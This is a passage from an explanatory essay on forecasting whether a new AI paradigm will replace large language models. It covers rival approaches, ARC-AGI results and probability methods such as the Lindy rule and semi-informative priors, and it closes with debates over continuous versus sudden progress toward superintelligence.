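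### AMI Labs and its rivals

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion. The company planned to spend its first year entirely on research, with industrial products some years away, according to the newsletter *The Billion-Dollar Bet on 'World Models'*. In autumn 2026 a co-founder, Michael Rabbat, said it was still researching and building, and gave no timetable for products, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. AMI's lack of products so far is therefore weak evidence against its approach.

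LeWorldModel, a recent project LeCun developed with researchers at Meta and the Quebec institute Mila, has only about 15 million parameters. It learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels. French Tech Journal reports that its prediction error jumps when an object seems to teleport, so it has learned some basic regularities of physics. Models with pretrained encoders still do better in visually complex 3D environments.

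Other world models could succeed even if JEPA fails. A university in Abu Dhabi released one, PAN 2, in November 2026. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video, so people can check the prediction against what happens. Google DeepMind, a leading developer of LLMs, is also building generative world models. A forecast about "world models" should therefore specify whether a system that generates pixels, or an LLM with a world model attached, would count.

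The case for JEPA in particular would weaken if the lowest prediction error it can reach stopped falling despite new data and training methods, or if robots controlled by descendants of LLMs stayed ahead on the hardest tasks as both kinds of model grew. LeCun's broader claim about human-level intelligence is harder to test because no single score would settle it.

### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human data mostly learns what people already know. To go further, they say, it should act in an environment over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a student's exam grades or a patient's heart rate.

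Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a central method, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from each situation s. After acting, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + a × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 60 percent, and one move later at 70 percent. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position by a tenth of the difference, to 61 percent. The program can therefore learn before the game ends and without human examples.

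Learning from experience has produced the most impressive results of any approach in this group. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A similar program, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi. These games have exact rules, a clear winner, and simulators that can play millions of games quickly. The programs improved steadily with practice, but that trend is weak evidence of how well the approach would work on tasks without those advantages, and no comparable record of improvement exists for an agent that learns general skills from scratch.

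AI systems that learn from experience may need a great deal of it. Transformer points out that a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Supporters of learning from experience criticise LLMs for needing too much data, but this approach has the same problem unless somebody finds a more efficient way to learn.

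This approach is hard to judge because LLM developers already use a great deal of reinforcement learning. If LLMs keep improving through practice, Silver and Sutton will have been right about the value of experience but wrong about the need to move away from human data. A better test is whether agents that start without human text can catch up with agents that start as LLMs, for example at using a computer. If they are still far behind after receiving similar amounts of compute, that would count against the need to move away from human data. Silver has left Google DeepMind to try to build agents that start without human text, and his company, Ineffable Intelligence, has reportedly raised about $1 billion.

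### Neurosymbolic systems and the ARC-AGI record

Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable at reasoning because they lack explicit rules and symbols. Neurosymbolic systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry from 2024, add them. In AlphaGeometry, a symbolic program derives everything that follows logically from a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. Its successor solved 84 percent of a larger set, up from 54 percent for the original. This is progress, but in geometry, a subject whose rules mathematicians had already written down.

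Marcus also counts LLMs that write and run computer code as neurosymbolic, and in 2025 he presented their success as a vindication of his approach. He has a point, since the code follows explicit rules. But if his approach includes any LLM with a code interpreter, almost any future success of LLMs will confirm it. His claim could be proved wrong if it were that an LLM will never reason reliably without such tools.

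Chollet worries that models do well on familiar kinds of problems but can't learn a new task from a few examples. His company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a search for a short program that reproduces the examples. He also designed the ARC-AGI tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 and contains only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Its designers meant it to be hard for the AI systems of the time. In May 2025 the best score among leading models was 3.0 percent. In September 2026 a table from OpenAI listed a best score of 95.0 percent.

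The sceptics reply that the systems had changed. Chollet had already made this argument about the first version of the test, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent and its o3 model 75.7 percent in December 2024. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough, but thought it succeeded by searching through possible chains of reasoning as it worked on each puzzle. In his view, years of larger pretraining runs had barely raised scores, so pretraining alone had failed, as he expected.

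His reply is correct about pretraining, but it doesn't support a forecast that LLMs would need to be replaced, because reasoning models are still LLMs. Anybody who expected ARC-AGI-2 to remain unsolved for many years was also wrong, whichever ingredient raised the scores. The scores do not prove that models now learn new tasks as flexibly as people do, since developers can train models on similar puzzles. OpenAI included many of the public training puzzles when it trained the version of o3 that set the 2024 record. Even so, scores rose 92 percentage points in 16 months, so a low score on a new test is poor evidence that the current paradigm can't pass it.

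### Sutskever's undisclosed programme

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it has raised about $3 billion. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has less talent for other work than a student who practised for 100 hours. He thought a system that could learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

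Because Sutskever has not disclosed his method, outsiders have no demonstration to judge and no results to extrapolate. Apart from his track record, the main public evidence is the money he has raised, and investors can reasonably back something that will probably fail. If success would pay 100 times the investment, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough to break even on average. The same reasoning applies to the billion dollars invested in AMI Labs. Sutskever's forecast can be proven wrong, but not until 2045 if it is judged by the upper end of his range.

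### Do experts think the current paradigm is enough?

The best-known survey on this question comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which reported in March 2025. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76 percent of those who answered this question considered success unlikely or very unlikely.

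Respondents were not asked about a new paradigm, though this result is often taken as support for one. A researcher who expects AGI from a transformer with continual learning and better memory could also answer "unlikely", because those additions go beyond scaling. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. They also answered before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2.

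The broad consensus that Genewein and colleagues report, without citing a survey, is also about the current paradigm as it stands. Both sources support the claim that something has to be added, but neither shows that most experts expect world models, or any other rival, to replace LLMs.

### The transformer wager

Rush and Frankle's bet will be settled on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if a "transformer-like" model still leads on most language benchmarks. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, at one point gave him a 64 percent chance in *Is attention all you need?*, far below the 98 percent on Metaculus. One trader who had bet against transformers gave up because he expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and focus on improving reinforcement learning. His reason resembles Rush's worry that the field would stop investing in alternatives.

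The remaining doubt is mostly about what counts as "transformer-like". Some developers now combine transformer layers with layers of Mamba, a relative of the S4 design that Rush favoured, and the two men might disagree about whether such a hybrid qualifies. Otherwise Frankle looks almost certain to win, since the leading language models are still large transformers. His win would be little evidence of whether LeCun is right, because V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA use transformers too, and Frankle would still win if a JEPA overtook every LLM at language.

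## Can a probability be put on a discovery that has not been made?

None of the rivals to LLMs has a long enough record to show whether it will succeed. A forecaster might still hope to estimate the probability that some rival, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, will succeed within ten years. A well-known philosophical argument implies that this is impossible, but several simple formulas produce such an estimate.

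### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against people who believed, as many Marxists did, that they had found laws of history. He reasoned that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods.

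The second premise is the controversial one. The philosopher Richard McDonough summarises the reason for it by saying that to predict a piece of knowledge, people would have to know it before they came to know it. If a forecaster in 2015 had described exactly how the transformer would work, that forecaster would already have discovered it.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). A Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes a stronger version of the argument, that people cannot even ask many of the questions future scientists will ask. Aristotle, for example, could not have wondered about quantum electrodynamics, because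 he had none of the concepts.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise, that nobody has future knowledge now, is true only because he defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. A professor could similarly argue that students are sure to miss some exam questions because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is fair, but it matters little for forecasting, because history is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated and the article accepts that there will probably be more.

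A better reply is that a forecast need not include the content of the discovery. Mises Wire mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who knew what television would do and predicted it without knowing how to make a set. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads. In AI, "a leading model that does not use attention" is a clear enough target for a forecast, even though it doesn't specify what will replace attention.

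In a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that his argument does not refute every kind of social prediction, only predictions of developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. A new AI paradigm is clearly such a development, so he might not have accepted the reply. But his argument shows only that we can't know a discovery's content early, not that we can't estimate how often discoveries of a certain kind occur. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, though the insurer has records of thousands of fires.

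MacIntyre also cited a study that is encouraging for crude methods, according to *Summary of After Virtue by Alasdair MacIntyre*. In that study, forecasts of economic growth from sophisticated theories did worse than assuming the average rate of the previous ten years. But economic growth has a long record, and methods for forecasting discoveries have much less data to work with.

### The Lindy rule

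The simplest method uses only the age of the current approach. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

The exact formula follows from the assumption that we are looking at the approach at a random moment in its life. Suppose it will last T years in total and is now a years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The approach will last at least t more years if T is at least a + t, or in other words if a/T is at most a/(a + t). For a number that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of this is a/(a + t) itself:

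P(no shift within t more years) = a/(a + t)

The probability is three quarters when t is a third of a, and one half when t equals a. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of this argument in 1993 and applied it to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. Under the rule, the wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

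In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the rule to AI. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote in 2026, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for another advance as big, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five. Alexander is answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. He argues that even if AGI does need a new paradigm, they should give that paradigm a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years.

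For the transformer, the same rule also gives a 25 percent chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years and a 5 percent chance that it will be longer than 171 years.

The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock. This table applies the rule to most of the discoveries on Alexander's list:

| Last advance of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
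|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

The rows do not contradict one another, since we should expect small advances more often than big ones. But to choose a row, a forecaster has to know how big an advance AGI requires, and LeCun, Marcus and the supporters of LLMs disagree about that. An advance as big as the transformer also might not be the one AGI needs.

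The assumption that the question is asked at a random moment is questionable too. People tend to ask how long an approach will last when it is attracting a lot of attention or running into trouble. The number of people asking can also change. If it doubled every two years until the replacement arrived, about half of all the people who ever asked would have done so in the last two years, and the rule's median estimate of the time remaining would usually be much too long for them.

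A discovery also has to become useful. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a large laboratory could now give a promising new method enormous amounts of compute immediately. This seems plausible for a method that runs well on today's chips. But suitable hardware for the neural network that read postcode digits in 1989 took more than twenty years to arrive. If a method like that exists today, it has already been discovered, so the Lindy rule is being used to estimate the time until discovery when the remaining wait is for hardware.

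### Two shifts in seventy years

A forecaster could instead count how often big advances have happened. Researchers usually date the start of the field to 1956, when a group of them met at Dartmouth College. If deep learning and the transformer are the only advances of the required size since then, there has been one every 35 years. At that constant rate, the chance of another within ten years is

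1 − e^(−10/35) ≈ 25 percent

This is less than half the 53 percent that the Lindy rule gives for the transformer. Counting from 2010 gives two advances in 16 years and a chance of about 71 percent, but an estimate from a count that starts with a success tends to be too high.

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the rate has been constant since 1956, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from one advance every 290 years to one every 10 years. The chance of another within ten years could therefore be from 3 to 64 percent. Two events are also too few to test the method on past data, as Farmer and Lafond did with theirs.

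The rate has probably not been constant. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the number of researchers grew. Alexander thinks a field's growth usually offsets the increasing difficulty. Because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, he expects the next paradigm to arrive sooner than the Lindy rule predicts.

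He may be right, but that depends on how many people are looking for a replacement. If most of the new researchers work on improving LLMs, the field can grow quickly while the search for alternatives hardly grows. Rush worried about this when he bet against the transformer.

### Semi-informative priors

There are no past successes to count for something that has never happened, such as AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance that somebody would build AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI.

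Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after n failures and no successes

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is

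65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20 percent. Davidson considers this too high, because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The answer also changes with the length of a trial. With trials of one month, the ten-year figure is 99 percent.

He therefore replaces the initial 50 percent with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures,

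P(success on the next trial) = 1/(N + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, determines how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Suppose the initial chance is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. The chance falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, 1/150 if v is 1, and 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thinks 50 years of failure should not be very surprising to someone who started at 1/100, so a fall to 1/600 is too large. He uses v = 1 for most of the report.

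With v = 1, the fractions for successive years cancel as they do in Laplace's rule, leaving

P(no success within t more years) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n − 1 + t)

This is the Lindy rule for something N + n − 1 years old. The first-trial probability in effect adds N − 1 years to the search's age, to reflect how difficult the goal looked at the beginning. Davidson's central value for N is 300, so the search, which was 64 years old in 2020, counts as 363 years old. The chance of success in the next 16 years is then 16/(363 + 16), or 4.2 percent.

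Adding this imaginary age makes the starting date matter much less than it does in Alexander's calculation. With N = 300, moving the starting date to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. But the forecaster now has to choose N, and the chance is 12 percent with N = 50 and 1.5 percent with N = 1,000.

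Davidson bases his choice on four comparisons, each of which gives an estimate of 1/N or a limit on it:

| Comparison | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that have transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
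| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first comparison, Davidson lists 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. The list omits failed projects, as do Farmer and Lafond's data, and Davidson chose 1/300 partly to allow for this. The limit for technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. Giving a high probability to each of ten fields trying to build something transformative would imply an implausible number of transformations within a decade. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

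Davidson also tries other definitions of a trial. It can be a 1 percent increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI, or a 1 percent increase in the compute used to develop the largest system. Each further increase of 1 percent takes more people or more compute than the last, so these definitions allow for ideas getting harder to find. But both totals have grown fast, which packs many trials into each year and raises the chance of AGI by 2036:

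| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combines the three definitions, includes a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and gets an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other choices that he finds plausible give between 1 and 18 percent by 2036. He set the weights by intuition. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams and stresses that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the results.

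The method's biggest weakness is that it ignores how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the AI systems of 2020 were far less capable than AGI. Today the same omission could make them too low. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the calendar-year version with N = 300 gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI by 2036, even though in those years LLMs went from writing passable paragraphs to completing software tasks that take people days.

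This weakness matters less for a paradigm that nobody has discovered, since there is no progress to ignore. Davidson's method is therefore probably more suitable for that question than for AGI, where forecasters have other evidence. But they would need a new value of N and would have even less to base it on.

### Why drug developers know their odds

Drug companies also have to judge whether untested ideas will work, and they have done so thousands of times. In 2019 Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo used records of more than 21,000 compounds to estimate that 13.8 percent of drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in approval. The rate was 3.4 percent for cancer drugs and 33.4 percent for vaccines against infectious diseases. Laws and medical journals require companies to register most trials at or near the start, so the records include failures too.

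These rates help predict how many compounds in a large group will succeed, but not whether a particular one will. A company with 100 unrelated candidates, each with a 13.8 percent chance of approval, can expect about 14 approvals, and probably between 7 and 21, without understanding why any of them will succeed.

Nobody has such a list for AI paradigms. Historians of AI remember the perceptron, expert systems and deep learning because they became important, but no one has counted the rival designs that researchers proposed and abandoned. Studies such as the one by Zhao and colleagues give success rates for modifications of the transformer, but these rates may be a poor guide to attempts to replace it.

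Drug trials also have a shared definition of success, approval by a regulator, which Rush and Frankle's bet lacked.

### Something will work, or this will work

Even without a known success rate, it is safer to predict that something will work than that a particular idea will. Suppose 50 groups are each working on a different replacement for LLMs, and each has a 2 percent chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show how the odds combine. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

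1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

Almost every group trying to replace LLMs will fail, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing will replace them.

The calculation depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that all 50 approaches are hopeless, perhaps because they all need a kind of hardware that doesn't exist. If they are not hopeless, each has a 4 percent chance. Each group's overall chance is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

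½ × (1 − 0.96^50) ≈ 43.5 percent

Failures should also lower a forecast more when the approaches may share an obstacle. If 25 of the groups have failed and all the groups are independent, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one of the other 25 will succeed. If the groups may share an obstacle, the chance that all are hopeless has risen from 50 to 74 percent, and the chance of a success among the remaining 25 is only 17 percent.

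In drug development, for example, many experimental treatments for Alzheimer's disease relied on the idea that removing a protein called amyloid from the brain would help patients, and for years they failed one after another. A company that treated each of them as an independent attempt would have been far too optimistic.

Today's rivals to LLMs are probably less alike than those drugs, because their supporters disagree about what LLMs lack. If LeCun is wrong, for example, that doesn't make Marcus's approach less likely to work. But the rivals all compete with LLMs for money, researchers and chips, so if LLMs keep getting most of these, several good ideas could fail for the same reason.

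### If AI does the research

All of these estimates rest on past rates of discovery, and AI systems that do research could change the rate. Alexander expects them to speed up the search for new paradigms. If they doubled its speed from now on, each year would count as two in the Lindy rule:

P(no shift within t more years) = a/(a + 2t)

The median wait for an advance as big as the transformer would fall from 9 years to 4.5, and the chance of one within ten years would rise from 53 to 69 percent.

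METR attributed most of a similar speed-up at Anthropic to AI, but that speed-up was in making LLMs better at well-specified tasks. Looking for a replacement for LLMs is different because it requires choosing an unproven idea and working on it for years before anyone can tell whether it was a good choice.

The evidence on whether AI can make such choices is mixed. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues tested beat human experts at comparing ideas from published papers, but the AI-generated ideas in Si and colleagues' study turned out worse than reviewers had expected. Those ideas came from a 2024 model, and later models may well have better judgement.

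AI could also help by allowing many more attempts. In the example with independent groups, going from 50 attempts to 100 raises the chance of at least one success from 64 to 87 percent. If there is an even chance that all the approaches are hopeless, the chance of success rises only from 43.5 to 49 percent, and no number of similar attempts can bring it above 50. AI systems trained on the same papers might well propose similar ideas. To do better, they would have to find approaches that avoid the shared obstacle.

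AI systems that speed up the search for new approaches would also keep improving LLMs. A new approach has to beat the best existing systems before developers will switch to it, so if AI speeds up work on LLMs more than the search for alternatives, a replacement could take longer to arrive even with more discoveries each year.

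## Would a new paradigm break the trend or continue it?

A new approach may replace LLMs before anyone can check a long-range AI forecast, but the forecast could still be right. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors worked over a range of sizes, and then engineers needed another. People who extended the overall trend made good forecasts without knowing what the later techniques would be. If AI paradigms follow one another in the same way, forecasters can extrapolate through a shift without predicting it; otherwise, their extrapolations are reliable only until the next shift.

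Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, keeps rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year for five years, and then LLMs stop improving. A forecaster who extended this trend from the start would have predicted a gain of 140 points over ten years. The scenarios below are hypothetical.

| What happens after five years | Gain over ten years | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
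| A new paradigm takes over at once, at the same rate | 140 | none |
| Progress stops for six months, then resumes at the same rate | 133 | 7 too high |
| Progress stops for four years, then resumes at the same rate | 84 | 56 too high |
| A new paradigm brings two years of progress at once, then the same rate | 168 | 28 too low |
| A new paradigm doubles the rate | 210 | 70 too low |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) are 36 points apart. A short delay would hardly matter to the forecast, but a long delay or a change of pace would make it useless.

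### The case for continuity

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI even if LLMs never become AGI. He writes that past paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an older approach stopped improving with more compute. LLMs still benefit from scale, so the leading labs won't risk pursuing a replacement. If LLMs stop benefiting, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where LLMs stopped, at the same rate.

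The claim about the starting point is fairly safe, because developers won't switch to a system worse than the one they have. The claim about the rate is less safe, because while compute might drive progress at a similar pace under any paradigm, a new method could also use compute much more or less efficiently.

For the delay to last only a few months, a replacement must also be nearly ready when LLMs stall. Alexander's Lindy rule implies an 82 percent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer is more than two years away, so a stall in two years' time could easily last much longer than he expects. Even an existing discovery may have to wait for suitable hardware, as neural networks did. If AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough to get past its current limits, that could take many years, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

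Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended a more general form of continuity in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, who had long expected powerful AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano argued that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people try many approaches to it, so most progress in fields with a lot of spending is gradual. A new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one. In a small field it may be ignored until it takes the lead, but in a large field people usually invest in it well before then, often on a scale comparable to the older approach. Observers can then watch both approaches improve continuously and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

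Such an estimate could be off by a decade, since the point where two error curves cross is very sensitive to their slopes. But if Christiano is right, forecasters can watch for heavy investment, because whatever replaces LLMs will probably attract far more than a billion dollars while it still performs worse than they do. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised about a billion dollars, which is little compared with what LLM developers spend.

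*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, supports the view that the trend would continue, using the same averaging argument that explains the steady fall in solar prices. A breakthrough on one of a field's many problems rarely causes a jump in the field's overall progress. However, the paper allows that a large enough paradigm shift could create an entirely new set of problems and a different rate of progress. The argument is therefore weakest for the largest shifts, which are the ones forecasters most need it to cover.

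One critic of Christiano's view objected that it depends on where we draw the boundaries of a field. When the Wright brothers began, the field of flight was fairly crowded if we include balloons and airships, but the field of powered aeroplanes was not. After any surprise, a defender of continuity can say that the successful group was working in a small field. The best reply is to fix the boundary beforehand by asking about a broad measure, such as the output of the whole economy, which may grow smoothly even when small fields jump. Even this doesn't rule out a small field whose product matters enormously, as the atomic bomb did.

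Christiano himself was not certain that progress would be continuous. He gave about a 30 percent chance to the world economy doubling within a single year without first doubling over four years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance to something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario.

### Byrnes's case for a break

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, expects a much sharper break. In June 2025 he predicted that LLMs would never scale to superintelligence and that somebody would eventually find a different learning algorithm, more like the brain's. He thought this approach might look irrelevant for years, but that once it could do impressive intellectual work that LLMs can't, it would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. He expected the step to take zero to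 two years of calendar time, and he did not rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet humans with this same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution had not prepared them for any of it. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack and researchers have not yet found.

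He also thinks that LLMs became useful unusually early because they imitate human text, but, like Silver and Sutton, he expects imitation to make it hard for them to go far beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep such a system from superintelligence but wouldn't already have kept it from doing impressive work. Once it matched a person, developers could make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.

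Finally, Byrnes expects the new approach to need very little compute. He guesses that developers could train a human-level system on something like a single gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the compute that went into training LLMs in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to build one, and forecasters could not use today's scaling laws to predict its performance.

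An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but some do, and he gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. The cortex is good evidence that researchers have missed something about learning, but much weaker evidence that they will find the missing part all at once. His critics disagree with him most about whether the discovery would be that sudden.

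### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. LLMs also have a fairly simple core, which he thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain, but they took many years of research to reach their present level. He expects developers to combine early versions of the new paradigm with LLMs, so that its contribution merges into the existing trend. He also expects it to work first on very large computers, because researchers usually get something working inefficiently before they make it efficient. He predicts that somebody with a much larger cluster would train a system that could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

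Byrnes doubts that developers could usefully combine the two. When a person hears a remark she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, whereas an LLM learns to repeat the remark in similar contexts. He suspects that adding this tendency to repeat to a human brain would interfere with understanding. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, which doesn't have to be the way LLMs use it.

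A third participant argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. Another replied that engineers copying a finished machine may not find the parts in a useful order. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. How smooth AI progress would be could therefore depend on whether researchers copy the brain or invent their own methods.

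Both sides cite DeepMind's game-playing programs. Byrnes compares his brain-like system to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more. Greenblatt points out that computers took many years to pass through the range of human skill in chess and Go, and that programs using human games and rules of thumb played quite well before AlphaZero.

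He also estimates how much more compute the last stretch took. He measures skill in standard deviations among human players, and estimates that AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 of them for each tenfold increase in compute. To go from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, it would need 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI systems at the level of top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb would take

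10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times the compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30- to 300-fold increase takes about 1.5 to 2.5 years, and a 38,000-fold increase takes more than 4.5 years.

These waits apply only if the first version already uses about as much compute as developers can get. If it ran on a single graphics card, a large laboratory could give it 300 times as much almost immediately, and a leading developer could even provide 38,000 times as much. People therefore disagree about speed largely because they disagree about how much compute the first impressive version will need. Greenblatt's expectation fits the history of deep learning better. But the better LLMs become, the more a rival paradigm must do to impress anyone, so it could be closer to superintelligence when people first notice it.

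Byrnes extends the game analogy by comparing LLMs to the older Go programs and his new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt thinks this comparison suggests a slower transition than Byrnes expects, in which LLMs would automate much human work first and the new approach would then need a year or two and enormous computing resources to beat the best people.

Greenblatt still takes the possibility of a jump seriously. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, an algorithmic advance will suddenly add at least two years of progress, and about a 20 percent chance that this will happen before very advanced superintelligence. He gives about a 3 percent chance to the extreme case, in which a team with fewer than 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, goes from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of better-resourced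 groups.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in past technologies. The researchers collected 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. At each new data point, they compared progress with the earlier trend and expressed any excess in years. For example, if something had been improving by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

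A discontinuity counted as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break convincing. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Nuclear weapons, for example, increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend.

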